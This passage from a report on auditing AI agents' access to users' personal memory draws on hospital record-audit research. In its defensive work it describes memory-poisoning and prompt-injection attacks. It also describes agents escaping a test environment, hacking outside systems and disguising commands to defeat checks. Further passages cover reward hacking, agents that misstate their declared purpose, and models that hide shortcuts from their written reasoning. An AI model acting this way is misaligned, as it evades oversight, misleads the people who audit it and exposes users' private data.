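The probability of four or more is about 1.9%, so an alarm set at four would go off by chance about once a year. Raising the threshold to five lowers the probability to about 0.4%, or one chance alarm about every five years. A single user may go years without an emergency, so every override for that user deserves a review.

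To find the cause, the reviewer can first group the overrides by memory and task. If the agent made the requests, the reviewer can then run each task again without the text that came from outside, several times over because a model's behaviour varies. An invented breakdown of the 30 reads might look like this:

| Reads | Memory | Task | Without outside text | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epilepsy and its medication | Paramedic's request | Not rerun | Real emergency |
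| 22 | "Book a room with a shower" | Hotel searches | Override still used | Label too narrow |
| 7 | Epilepsy and its medication | Comparing travel insurance | Override not used | Instructions on a web page |

The shower note probably inherited its label from the epilepsy memory. If the user agrees to allow the note for travel and the 22 overrides disappear the following week, the label was causing them.

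The result for the insurance searches shows that something on the pages prompted the override, but not that the pages were malicious. An ordinary insurance form may ask about medical conditions, so the reviewer still has to read the pages. If a person invoked the override, rerunning the task won't help, and the reviewer should instead ask the user what happened and look for other signs of an emergency, such as a call for an ambulance.

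The developer should not widen any label until this check is complete. Otherwise an attacker could turn repeated overrides into permanent access. The alarm should not disable the override for everyone, since a paramedic may still need it. The developer can stop the agent from invoking the override and leave the emergency screen working.

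## Auditing what was read

Like every other check made after the event, the override alarm works only if somebody reads the log. An Australian survey shows what can happen when nobody does. In 2022 healthcare organisations used the emergency function of My Health Record 6,557 times, or about 546 times a month, up from 205 in March 2019. The agency that runs the system logs every use. In 2023 the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that, according to the log, had used the function in 2022.

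According to OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024), 272 organisations responded, some only in part. Of the 222 that answered the question about how often they had used the override, 145 (65%) said they had not used it, and only 37 gave an accurate number. Under 13% of respondents reviewed access logs. About 28% kept their own record of each override, but nearly all of those records had gaps. Sixteen organisations had noticed actual or possible misuse, which the law requires them to report to both the agency and OAIC. Six said they had told the agency and five said they had told OAIC, but OAIC could confirm only three of those five reports.

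The figure on frequency is the most reliable, because OAIC could compare the answers with the agency's log. For the other figures, OAIC relied on respondents' answers and did not require supporting documents. The person who filled in the form may not have known what colleagues did, especially in the 14% of organisations where 20 or more staff could open the system. OAIC also chose organisations partly for how much they used the system and could not include public hospitals, so the 65% is not an estimate for Australian health care as a whole.

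The survey does not show how many overrides were improper. Just 14 respondents gave only unauthorised reasons, such as training staff, but many others could not give a reason because they did not know the override had happened. The questions prompted some organisations to review their overrides, including possible cases of inappropriate access.

The agency's log was complete but could not show whether a patient had been in danger. The clinics were better placed to judge that, but few of them checked. An agent's log could similarly go unused, because the company holds the log while the user knows what the errand was.

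### What the log must record

A row in a hospital log is short. In the examples in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, it contains a worker's number, a patient's number, an action such as opening the medications tab, and the time. An agent's log needs more than that to be auditable. These are the entries for reading the passport number in the hotel example, all with a time:

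| Entry | Example | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and version | Passport record as saved in March | Which information the agent read |
| Requester | The assistant, in a session on the user's phone | Which agent asked, and for whom |
| Declared purpose | Registering as a guest, with the certificate for the request | Why the agent asked |
| Gate decision | Number and nationality admitted, place of birth removed | Whether the gate followed its rules |
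| Exact context | All the text the model had at its next step | What else could have influenced the model |
| Later tool calls | Registration form sent to the hotel | Where the information went |

The log should record what the memory store returned as well as what the agent asked for. Zhang and colleagues logged the name, inputs and result of every tool call in their tests of over-reading. If the log omits results, a search for "conference hotel" looks harmless even if it returned details of the user's dispute with their employer.

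When software automatically inserts a memory into the model's context, the audit log needs a separate entry because the model makes no tool call. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) reports attacks in which a planted memory made an agent send information to an attacker. The log of tool calls showed a read before the message in all 39 successful attacks where the agent fetched the memory with a tool, but in none of the 57 where the software inserted it. Common standards for software monitoring already define a separate retrieval event that developers can use.

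Agents rewrite their notes, so it matters which version an agent read. *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails* argues that restoring records to their state at the time of care is the best way to settle accountability in a lawsuit. Someone reviewing an agent likewise needs to see the memory as it was when the agent read it.

The entries must also be linked to each other. In a case from *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker disguises a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent stores the rule, then recalls it in a later session and runs the command. An auditor starts from the deletion, finds the same command in the recalled memory, and traces that memory back to when the agent mistook the command for a user preference. Developers can't add such links afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents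 with persistent memory, found that research on auditing is sparse, and that without a record of where a memory came from, an auditor can inspect only its current contents.

### Protecting the log

A log with all these entries duplicates the memory store. Each saved context repeats the memories that the gate admitted, and an entry for a refusal reveals the withheld memory just as a notice to the model would. If the user deletes the memory of the epilepsy, the diagnosis may remain in dozens of saved contexts.

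A developer can reduce the risk by splitting the log. The permanent rows would refer to each memory by a random identifier rather than a code calculated from its text, since someone could work out a passport number by trying every possible number until the code matched. The full contexts would go into a separate encrypted store, and the software would delete them after perhaps 30 days. The agent should have no access to either part, and the software should log everyone who reads them.

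Deleting the contexts means that a reviewer who learns of a problem after two months can no longer see what the model read. A reasonable compromise would be to keep contexts longer for the few reads that have been questioned.

### What the two kinds of log can show

An agent's log can contain more than a hospital's, which can show that a nurse opened a chart but not what she noticed or later told a neighbour. If the software records every route in and out, the agent's log can contain everything the model was given and everything it sent. A reviewer can also rerun a step several times without one of the memories to see whether the result changes, whereas a hospital cannot find out what a nurse would have done if she had not read the chart.

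Hospital reviewers can also interview the nurse, whereas a model asked for its reasons only produces more text. They can compare the log with appointments, laboratory orders and prescriptions, which staff created for other purposes. Reviewers of a personal assistant have less independent evidence of what its user wanted, and some hospital methods depend on such evidence more than others.

### Rules that flag suspicious reads

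In the simplest method, a compliance officer describes risky kinds of access, such as opening the record of a relative or a colleague. Software then checks each row of the log for them, using the hospital's data on its staff and patients, and the officer investigates the matches.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) tested auditing rules on 8 million accesses from one week. Some flags came up more often than the researchers expected in theory, and five simple clinical reasons explained 16% to 43% of the high-risk accesses. The rest were not necessarily abuse, because nurses sometimes treat their colleagues and the database may not record every reason for access.

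Rules can look much better in a simulation. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, generated 500 sessions, 99 of them suspicious. The rules used details such as the time of day, the days since discharge, and whether the reader worked outside the organisation that held the record. They found all 99, and about 85% of their flags were correct. But a fifth of the sessions were suspicious, far more than a real hospital would expect, and Hoang knew what kinds of misuse to plant.

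A useful rule for auditing an agent has to be specific, for example "the agent read an identity number and no registration followed". Leong tested a broader rule on 13 models, flagging any session in which the agent read a memory and then sent a message. It flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of ordinary sessions, because that is what users ask an assistant to do. Flagging messages to outside recipients was no better, since it caught all 129 legitimate business emails in one test. Combining the two rules still flagged 45%.

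### Clearing the reads that an event explains

A reviewer can also work from the opposite direction and set aside every read that has a known reason. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, start from the observation that most of the reasons are already in the hospital's database. Suppose the log shows that Dr Dave opened Alice's chart:

1. The software looks for a chain of records that leads from Alice to Dr Dave.
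2. It finds that Alice had an appointment with him, and turns this into a sentence that a patient or auditor can read.
3. If it finds no chain, it leaves the access for a person to review.

An appointment between Alice and another doctor would not explain why Dr Dave opened the chart. The general pattern, "the patient had an appointment with the person who opened the record", is a template that can explain thousands of accesses. Software can discover templates by searching the database for chains that explain at least 1% of the logged accesses, and an administrator then approves the sensible ones.

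Appointments list the doctor but not the nurses. To fill that gap, Fabbri and LeFevre grouped staff who opened the same patients' charts. A chart opened by *n* people adds 1/*n*² to the link between any two of them, so a chart opened by only two people links them more strongly than one opened by fifty. An algorithm then divided the staff into groups whose members had strong links to each other. One group contained people from the cancer centre, and another contained psychiatric staff, including medical students on a psychiatry rotation.

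The method was tested on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. Basic templates explained 90% of accesses, and adding the groups raised this to over 94%.

Most of that success came from a single template, under which an access counts as explained if the same person had opened the same record before. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses. With the groups and with data on tests and medication, the discovered templates explained 73% of them.

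The repeat template is a serious weakness for finding snoopers. After the medical secretary in Worcestershire had opened each of the 156 people's records once, the software would have counted her other 1,600 or more accesses as explained. An auditor should therefore concentrate on first accesses and give each repeat the same status as the first.

Fabbri and LeFevre also checked whether the templates would explain accesses that never took place. They paired staff and patients at random to create as many fake accesses as the real log contained. With broad groups and data on appointments, visits and documents, more than 90% of the explained first accesses were real, but this fell to 66% when they added data on tests and medication. Random pairs are also an easy test, because real snoopers look up people they know, often on wards where they work. A nurse who reads a colleague's chart may belong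 to the same group as the colleague's doctor, in which case the software would count her access as explained.

Even so, the method makes review more manageable. In *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018) sorted more than 60,000 accesses at a university hospital as plausible or questionable. The hospital's data protection officer could then concentrate on the questionable ones instead of checking random samples, as before.

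For an agent, the audit must explain each read using evidence the gate did not already use. The gate admits a memory because the declared purpose fits the label and the certificate. An audit that repeats this comparison will clear every read the gate admitted, including those it admitted by mistake. Later events are better evidence. For example, a read of the passport number is explained if the agent then sent a registration form to a hotel and the reservation service has a booking there in the user's name. If the agent read the number because a comparison site had offered member prices, there is no booking and the read stays on the reviewer's list. Faking such an event takes an attacker extra effort, as it does when behaviour is checked against a plan.

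### Looking for unusual reads

Anomaly detection software describes each access by features such as the hour, the reader's job and the patient's last visit. It learns which combinations are usual, scores each access by how far it departs from them, and sends the highest-scoring accesses to a reviewer. It doesn't need a list of forbidden acts or known reasons for access. In Hoang's simulation, one such method, Isolation Forest, raised fewer alerts than the rules but missed more of the planted sessions.

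If experts have already judged some accesses, software can learn from their verdicts instead. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, used data from two Boston hospitals, whose staff had made 34.1 million accesses in six months. Security officers had judged only 1,504 of them, of which about one in eight was a violation. The researchers adapted collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, to predict which groups of staff were likely to open which groups of patients' records improperly.

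The best version ranked a violation as more suspicious than a proper access about 99% of the time, compared with 97% for a standard statistical model. One pattern it found was that accesses to the records of patients dead for more than a year were very likely to be improper.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works. The officers tended to judge conspicuous cases. They also picked out suspicious people and sampled their accesses, so for each member of staff either all the judged accesses were violations or none were. The researchers removed people's identities for this reason, but the test still provides little evidence of how the method would perform on an otherwise careful employee who looks up a neighbour once.

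Results on simulated logs vary with the set-up. In a simulation by Yeng and colleagues, the best precision (the share of flags that are correct) was 65.5% with one approach and 99.8% with another. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that tests on real audit logs are still rare. One reason is that the logs are sensitive, which prevented Menon and colleagues from publishing theirs.

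Anomaly detection works less well for a personal agent than for a hospital. Thousands of nurses do similar work, so an unusual access stands out, but one user's errands are few and varied. Reading the passport number for a first trip abroad would look anomalous, even though the user wants the agent to do it. A company could learn what is usual from all its users, but it would then have to analyse everyone's logs to protect each person.

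### Why most flags are false

Suppose an agent's users generate 10,000 reads, of which 10 are improper. A detector catches 90% of the improper reads and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It finds 9 of the 10 improper reads but also flags about 200 of the 9,990 proper ones, so only 9 of the roughly 209 flags the reviewer receives (about 4%) are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of reads that are improper, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of proper reads that it wrongly flags, then

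precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, false flags outnumber real ones unless *f* is even smaller. Hoang's rules wrongly flagged roughly 17 of 401 ordinary sessions, or about 4%. A fifth of the sessions were suspicious, so most flags were still correct. If 10 of 10,000 reads were improper, the same rules would raise about 445 flags, 435 of them false.

The detector is still worth having. A random sample of 209 reads would include an improper one only about one time in five. But reviewing 209 flags at five minutes each takes more than 17 hours, and serious cases take longer. The officers in Boston had to make phone calls, interview supervisors and search several systems, and could judge only a few hundred cases in each review period. At Michigan's volume, a false flag rate of 2% would produce about 90,000 false flags a week.

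Clearing explained reads first can greatly reduce the number of false flags. Suppose recorded events explain 94% of the proper reads and none of the improper ones. About 599 proper reads remain, and the detector wrongly flags 12 of them. The reviewer then has 21 flags, of which 9 are correct. The benefit depends on two assumptions, which are relaxed in the last two rows of the table.

| Method | Reads the detector examines | False flags | Improper reads found | Share of flags that are real |
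|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 10,000 | 200 | 9 | 4% |
| Explained reads cleared first | 609 | 12 | 9 | 43% |
| As above, but explanations also clear half the improper reads | 604 | 12 | 4 or 5 | 27% |
| As above with no improper reads cleared, but the detector wrongly flags 20% of what remains | 609 | 120 | 9 | 7% |

The third row describes an attacker who can create plausible explanations, or a snooper who works on the patient's ward. The reviewer would see a short list with a fair share of real cases and would not know that half the misuse was missing. The case in the fourth row may be common, because reads without an explanation tend to be unusual, and detectors flag unusual reads.

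Occasional random checks of cleared reads would help detect the problem in the third row, but at these rates it would take thousands of checks. A developer can learn more by planting improper reads in a test account and counting how many are cleared based on their explanations.

### Review by language models

A language model could read every log entry without needing interviews or supervisors. Researchers have measured how well models find faults in records of agents' coding and customer service work, but not in records of agents reading personal memory.

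What the judge model is given matters most. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a program produced 100 correct runs of a customer service desk and 300 copies with one fault each, such as a refund without the required check. In four of the six kinds of fault, the final reply to the customer stayed the same. A judge built on Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, was given only the request and the reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these four kinds of fault, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

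When the same model was given every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Most over-reading doesn't show in the agent's answer, so a model that reviews privacy also needs the full log.

That judge still missed some faults. In other runs, the agent's reply included an invented promise, such as having cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one wording every time, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 cases. On 60 runs by a real agent, it flagged 6 of the 13 that a rule checker had found faulty and 4 of the 47 that the checker had passed. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a detection rate of 99% but was useless as a reviewer because it flagged 397 of the 400 test runs.

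A hundred correct runs are also too few to establish that false flags are rare. Mohammadi calculates that the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, or up to 360 false flags in 10,000 reads. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could detect coding agents that stole data or damaged systems. The model detected 95.4% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, 60% of its flags would be correct if 8.1% of runs were harmful, but fewer than 2% would be correct if 10 in 10,000 reads were improper.

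Models may also be misled by what an agent writes about its own work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for runs in which an agent had reported success but failed. When the best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the runs by suspicion, the top 10% contained 13% of these failures, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection. A simple statistical detector trained on the text found 72%, although half its flags were false. The judges treated confident language as evidence that the agent had completed the task. A declared purpose such as "registering as a guest" might similarly sway a reviewing model. The developer could hide the declared purpose from the model and ask it to infer the purpose from the other entries.

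Newer and larger models may well do better, and a developer can test them with Mohammadi's method of matched pairs. In the hotel example, the developer takes the log of a proper booking, makes a copy in which the agent also reads the dispute, and checks that the model flags only the copy. The model should review only the reads that no event explains. Like a model that checks recalls, it should have no tools.

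### Review by the user

The person the information is about is often best able to recognise an improper read. A patient's complaint exposed the secretary in Worcestershire. Similarly, a user knows whether she asked for a hotel, and an access history would let her check what the agent read.

A record of what the agent read differs from a list of what it has stored. To find out what commercial assistants remembered, Jarin and colleagues first opened the product's memory page, if it had one, and then asked questions such as "What do you remember about me?" A memory page can show users that their passport number is stored, but not that the assistant read it on Tuesday for a comparison site. Asking the assistant is even less reliable than checking the page.

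Fabbri and LeFevre designed their explanations partly for patients who view their own history. A plain list of accesses is long and full of strangers, since a patient may know her doctor but not the radiologist who read her X-ray. "Radiologist Ron reviewed Alice's x-rays for Dr. Dave" is something she can check. The history of the hotel booking could be as short as this:

- Room preferences and shower note: read to choose a room.
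- Passport number: read to register you as a guest, and sent to the hotel.
- Email to your manager: no memories read.

Ordinary software should write these lines from the log, for the same reason that it should write permission prompts.

*MemoSync* (2026), a system for software developers who work with coding agents, also tells the user what effect each memory had. After each turn, a separate session of the agent reviews the exchange and gives every inserted memory one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped the work, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. In one example, Ben, a developer, has a stored rule for handling amounts of money. The audit reports that the agent broke the rule by charging a test order as 12.5, and Ben can make the rule mandatory for the next turn. The display also distinguishes the audit's findings from the agent's reports about itself.

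For privacy, "no visible effect" would be the most useful verdict. If the memory of the dispute enters the context for ten hotel bookings and never affects one, its label is probably too wide. But the verdict comes from a language model and can be wrong. A memory can also affect a message in ways that neither the user nor the model would notice.

An access history helps only if the user reads it, and most of the Australian clinics did not review their logs even though they were legally required to protect the records. A weekly message about the one or two reads not explained by any event would take the user less effort to review than a complete list. It could include a question she can answer from memory, such as "Did you register at a hotel on Tuesday?" If she answers no, the reviewer has a much stronger lead than a detector's score would provide.

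The history of what the agent read should be protected by the phone's lock, and notifications should omit sensitive details. Some people whose information the agent holds still could not see this history. For example, a user's sister who has no account with the assistant would never learn that it had read her address.

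## Responding when an audit finds misuse

Hospitals review their logs to catch people who read records improperly and to deter others. Staff know that a confirmed case can lead to a warning, a disciplinary hearing or dismissal. These penalties don't apply to a model that reads a passport number for a comparison site, so an agent's developer can copy only part of the hospital's response.

### A warning by email

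Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested the mildest response. From January to July 2018, monitoring software at a large US academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night and did not contact the other 225. The email said that the hospital had identified an access with no known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation.

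| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The difference is far too large to be chance, and an email costs almost nothing. But nearly all the repeats involved the same patient, so the trial mainly shows that a warning stops people from reopening a record. It provides little evidence about whether a warned employee will leave other patients' records alone, because even the unwarned group opened only 13 of those. An auditor who counted repeat accesses to the same patient's record as explained would have cleared 313 of the 326.

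The trial has several flaws. It took place at one hospital, and the same monitoring software was used to select participants and measure the result, so employees who learned to evade the software would have appeared to stop misusing records. The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized" but also states that the hospital selected the warned employees at random. Its paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which evidently belongs to another study. One author worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to records. These are reasons to run a second trial, though none easily explains the difference between 2% and 40%.

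The hospital also suspended all discipline until the trial ended, so nobody in either group saw a colleague punished for these accesses. The warning worked without punishment, at least for seven months.

### When misuse does not pay

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime offers an explanation. If *g* is what a person gains from misuse, *p* the probability of detection and *s* the penalty, then misuse does not pay when

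*p* × *s* > *g*.

Suppose a nurse would pay $50 to satisfy her curiosity about a neighbour, and losing her job would cost her $20,000. Reading the neighbour's chart is not worthwhile if she thinks the chance of being caught is above 50 / 20,000, or one in 400. If she thinks it is one in 1,000, the expected penalty is only $20 and she reads the chart. If an email the same night shows her that somebody is watching, and she raises her estimate to one in two, the expected penalty rises to $10,000, although the penalty itself has not changed. If a newspaper offered a nurse $4,000 for a celebrity's chart, the chance of being caught would have to exceed one in five to deter her.

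A hospital cannot inspect every access that closely. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, work out how to spread a limited number of inspections. In their model the hospital can inspect one of several targets. It announces the probability of inspecting each one and the size of the punishment, and an employee who knows both picks the most rewarding target. The employee's expected payoff from target *i* is

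*pᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *x*) + (1 − *pᵢ*)*uᵢ*,

where *uᵢ* is the value of the misuse if nobody inspects it, *aᵢ* the lower value if the hospital does, and *x* the punishment. Blocki and colleagues let the employee know the policy because an audit, like a good cipher, should still work when its method is public.

In the best plan, every target except the one the employee chooses receives either no inspections or just enough to make it no more attractive than the chosen one, since any more would be wasted. The table applies this to three invented records, assuming that a snooper keeps the gain even when caught and that the hospital wants to make the snooper's best remaining choice as unattractive as possible.

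| Record | Gain from reading it | Chance of inspection, penalty 5 | Chance of inspection, penalty 11 | Chance of inspection, penalty 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 6 | 70% | 55% | 27% |
| Colleague | 4 | 30% | 36% | 18% |
| Stranger | 1 | 0% | 9% | 5% |
| Best net gain for the snooper | | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the lightest penalty, inspecting the stranger's record would be pointless because a snooper does better by opening one of the other two. With the heaviest penalty, the hospital can deter all three kinds of snooping using only half its inspections.

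Blocki and colleagues also include a loss to the hospital that rises with *x*, because heavy penalties create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. This loss counts against the severe punishment that the arithmetic otherwise seems to favour. The Oslo survey similarly found that some staff had avoided records they needed because of the log. Blocki and colleagues also cite an earlier model by Zhao and Johnson, in which staff may break the glass at their own discretion and the hospital audits them afterwards.

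*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who apply for benefits and may misstate their circumstances. Declaring a purpose is like claiming a benefit category, since each determines what the applicant receives. Categories that bring larger benefits need more frequent audits, so a developer should check requests for "medical care" more often than requests for "choosing a room". Das and colleagues also show that, if no single applicant can shift the overall pattern of claims, adjusting audit rates to that pattern works no better than fixing them in advance. A developer could therefore publish an audit rate for each purpose and keep to it.

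Some auditors can judge only certain reads. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds inspectors who lack the expertise or authority to examine some targets. With a personal assistant, only the user can say whether she asked for a hotel, while checking whether the gate issued the right certificate takes an engineer.

### Whether an agent can be deterred

The people around an agent respond to penalties as hospital staff do. A partner who opens the emergency screen on a sleeping user's phone may well stop after a warning message the next morning. A nurse remembers a warning email, but a warning to the model doesn't carry over to its next session unless the software puts it in the context. A warning in the context is just another instruction, and the privacy instruction in PrivacyPeek only partly reduced over-reading.

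A penalty applied during training can have a lasting effect on a model. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that fines on people are limited by what they own, whereas a developer can set a model's penalties as high as it likes. Rare audits could then deter every type of agent in their analysis, provided that evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which sessions the auditor will check. For a memory store, this means keeping the log where the agent can't access it and choosing sessions for review only after they end. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make misuse less rewarding or concealment harder.

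An incident in July 2026 shows how agents may react when they expect a check. Agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Gans and Holden, many of the agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means. They carried on because they expected someone to check whether they had used the intended method, and they looked for ways to defeat that check. OpenAI's grader did not check the method. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) reports that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, although OpenAI found no attempt that altered the logs its own monitors read.

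The prospect of an audit therefore changed what these agents did, mostly for the worse. But OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking for the test, and a booking assistant has less reason to cover its tracks. Models may also differ in how strongly a grader influences them. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for models that have learned to pursue whatever earns reward instead of the intended task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. OpenAI also cautions that a model's thoughts about oversight may not stay visible in its written reasoning, so developers can't rely on seeing such motives there.

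### What a developer can change

The quickest response is to withdraw access. If an audit finds that the assistant read a user's passport number for a comparison site, the developer can block that memory the same day, before anyone knows the cause. But other users' assistants run the same model, so the fault remains for them. The block also prevents the assistant from registering this user at a hotel, and she may restore its access more broadly than before. Copies of the number may remain in the assistant's summaries, in saved contexts and in other agents that share the store.

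If the gate followed its instructions and misuse still occurred, correcting the label or rule fixes the cause. For example, if a certificate for the whole booking let the gate release the number too early, the developer can issue one for each step, then replay the logged session to confirm that the gate now blocks the early release. The fix protects every user at once and does not rely on the model to behave well. But the model can still ask for the number, or get it by a route the gate does not cover, such as opening a file directly. Corrections made after incidents also tend to add restrictions, and a gate that only gets stricter will eventually withhold too much.

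Replacing the model can also help, because some models over-read much less than others. But the new model will have faults of its own, and the developer has to start collecting audit results again.

Liability puts the penalty on the company that runs or develops the agent. Deterrence works better on a company than on a model, because a company can foresee a fine and has money to lose. If a company saves $1 million by leaving a fault in place, and regulators discover one in ten such faults, the fine must exceed $10 million to deter it. But a company's own audit makes discovery more likely, so a company that pays the full fine for everything it finds has a reason not to audit. In the model by Blocki and colleagues, violations that outsiders discover cost a hospital more than those its own audit finds. Regulators could preserve that difference by reducing the fine for faults that a company reports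 promptly.

A legal duty to report is weaker without such an incentive, as the Australian clinics showed. Hochberg proposes that developers report incidents and fixes to an independent body. The reports would state how long detection took, whether the fix penalised the failure or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result. Liability still doesn't help users when the company is bankrupt, or someone who runs an open-source agent on her own computer, because she is its operator.

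### Training the model on audit findings

An audit produces examples of proper and improper reads that the developer could use as training data, rewarding the model for completing errands and withholding the reward whenever the audit finds misuse. Hochberg, who works on evolution, treats such a penalty as a form of selection, because training favours any behaviour that still earns the reward, including misuse that the audit misses.

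His model might be adapted to an agent's memory as follows. A developer relies on a log of declared purposes instead of a gate. In training, completing an errand earns a reward of 1, and an audited misuse earns nothing. One errand cannot be completed properly because the site requires a passport number before it shows any price. Reading the number and declaring a false purpose each take effort worth 0.05.

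| What the agent does | Chance that the audit catches it | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | None | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the number and declares "comparing prices" | 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Reads the number and declares "registering as a guest" | 30% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Before the penalty, the agent has no reason to misstate its purpose. Afterwards, the false declaration is by far the best option. In general, if the audit catches open misuse with probability *d*ₒ and concealed misuse with probability *d*ₖ, and concealment costs *c*, then training favours concealment over open misuse when

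*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*.

The agent would give up on this errand rather than make a false declaration only if the audit caught more than 90% of such declarations. Meanwhile, the number of flags would fall, and the developer might conclude that the training had worked.

The penalty does work on errands the agent expects to complete properly. If honest work takes effort worth 0.2, it earns 0.80 on an errand the agent can certainly complete, compared with 0.60 for concealment. Concealment earns more only when the agent thinks there is more than a 25% chance that it cannot finish by permitted means. A strict recall gate makes such errands more common by withholding useful memories.

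One remedy is to reward the agent for reporting that it lacks permission or for asking the user. In this example, the reward would have to exceed 0.60, and the developer would have to check a sample of the reports so that the agent did not ask about errands it could have finished. OpenAI is adding such rewards after the July incident. It leaves the rewards unchanged for samples that its misalignment monitors flag, to avoid training concealment. In Hochberg's simulations, agents often failed to learn to report unless they were rewarded for it from the start of training.

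Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that separate alignment training may not be enough, because an agent that can tell this training apart from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during the training.

These results are theoretical, and Hochberg states that nobody has tested whether his conditions apply to the training of language models. Some of his own data also conflict with them. He reanalysed 266 published training runs that tested the effect of reducing a coding model's reward when a deception detector flagged it. A model could pass the test it could see but fail the hidden ones, and the gap between the two pass rates was more than 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without the penalty, compared with 13 of 90 at the highest penalty. Penalties can therefore reduce misconduct, but a low detector score was poor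 evidence that they had, because 75 of the 119 runs with low scores still had gaps of more than 10 points.

Google has seen a penalty affect what a model writes about its conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on its new model. The figures here come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the intended task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader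 could not see the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect the model using fewer such words.

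Developers should not train a model on how its declared purposes sound. The model writes these declarations about its own conduct, so if a developer penalises suspicious ones, the model may learn to write "registering as a guest" instead of an honest "comparing prices" and go on reading the same memories. The audit would then lose its most convenient evidence, because honest declarations help reviewers see where to look.

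The run does not show that this would happen. It was small, was not part of any production model, and concerned free-form reasoning. A gate can check a declared purpose against the user's request, so better wording does not help if the request does not support that purpose. The result also does not suggest that penalising the improper read itself would fail, or that the model intended to deceive anyone.

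If a developer does train on audit findings, it should judge the reads and tool calls that ordinary software recorded, and keep one audit method out of training. Hochberg suggests comparing the share of sessions each audit flags. Suppose the audit used in training catches 30% of concealed misuse and the separate one catches 70%. If 5% of sessions contain concealed misuse, the separate audit will flag two percentage points more sessions. If the misuse has stopped, the rates should match. The comparison fails when the model has learned to evade both audits, or when one audit raises more false alarms. Most audit findings are safer to use for correcting the gate and building tests for the next model.

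### After a disclosure

An auditor can tell from the log whether the agent sent a memory anywhere after reading it. If the passport number entered the context but no tool call followed, the software can end the session and delete the context and any notes made from it. Once the agent has sent the number, the recipient has a copy. The company can ask the recipient to delete it, and a court may order deletion, as one did with GuardDog. But the user cannot inspect the recipient's backups, and a manager who has read about the dispute will still know about it after the records are deleted.

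Telling the user lets her limit what happens next, and how much she can do depends on the memory:

| Memory disclosed | What the user can do once she knows |
|---|---|
| Passport number | Report it and apply for a new passport |
| Epilepsy and its medication | Explain it to the manager in her own words, and keep a record of how the manager treats her afterwards |
| Dispute with the employer | Tell her lawyer before the next meeting |
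| Sister's address | Warn her sister |
| Room preferences | Nothing, in most cases |

The notice to the user should name the memory, the recipient and the time, and state whether the company has asked for the memory to be deleted and fixed the fault. The notice also helps the audit, because the user may recognise the recipient or remember an instruction that explains the message. If the memory never left the agent's context, a line in the weekly summary is enough.

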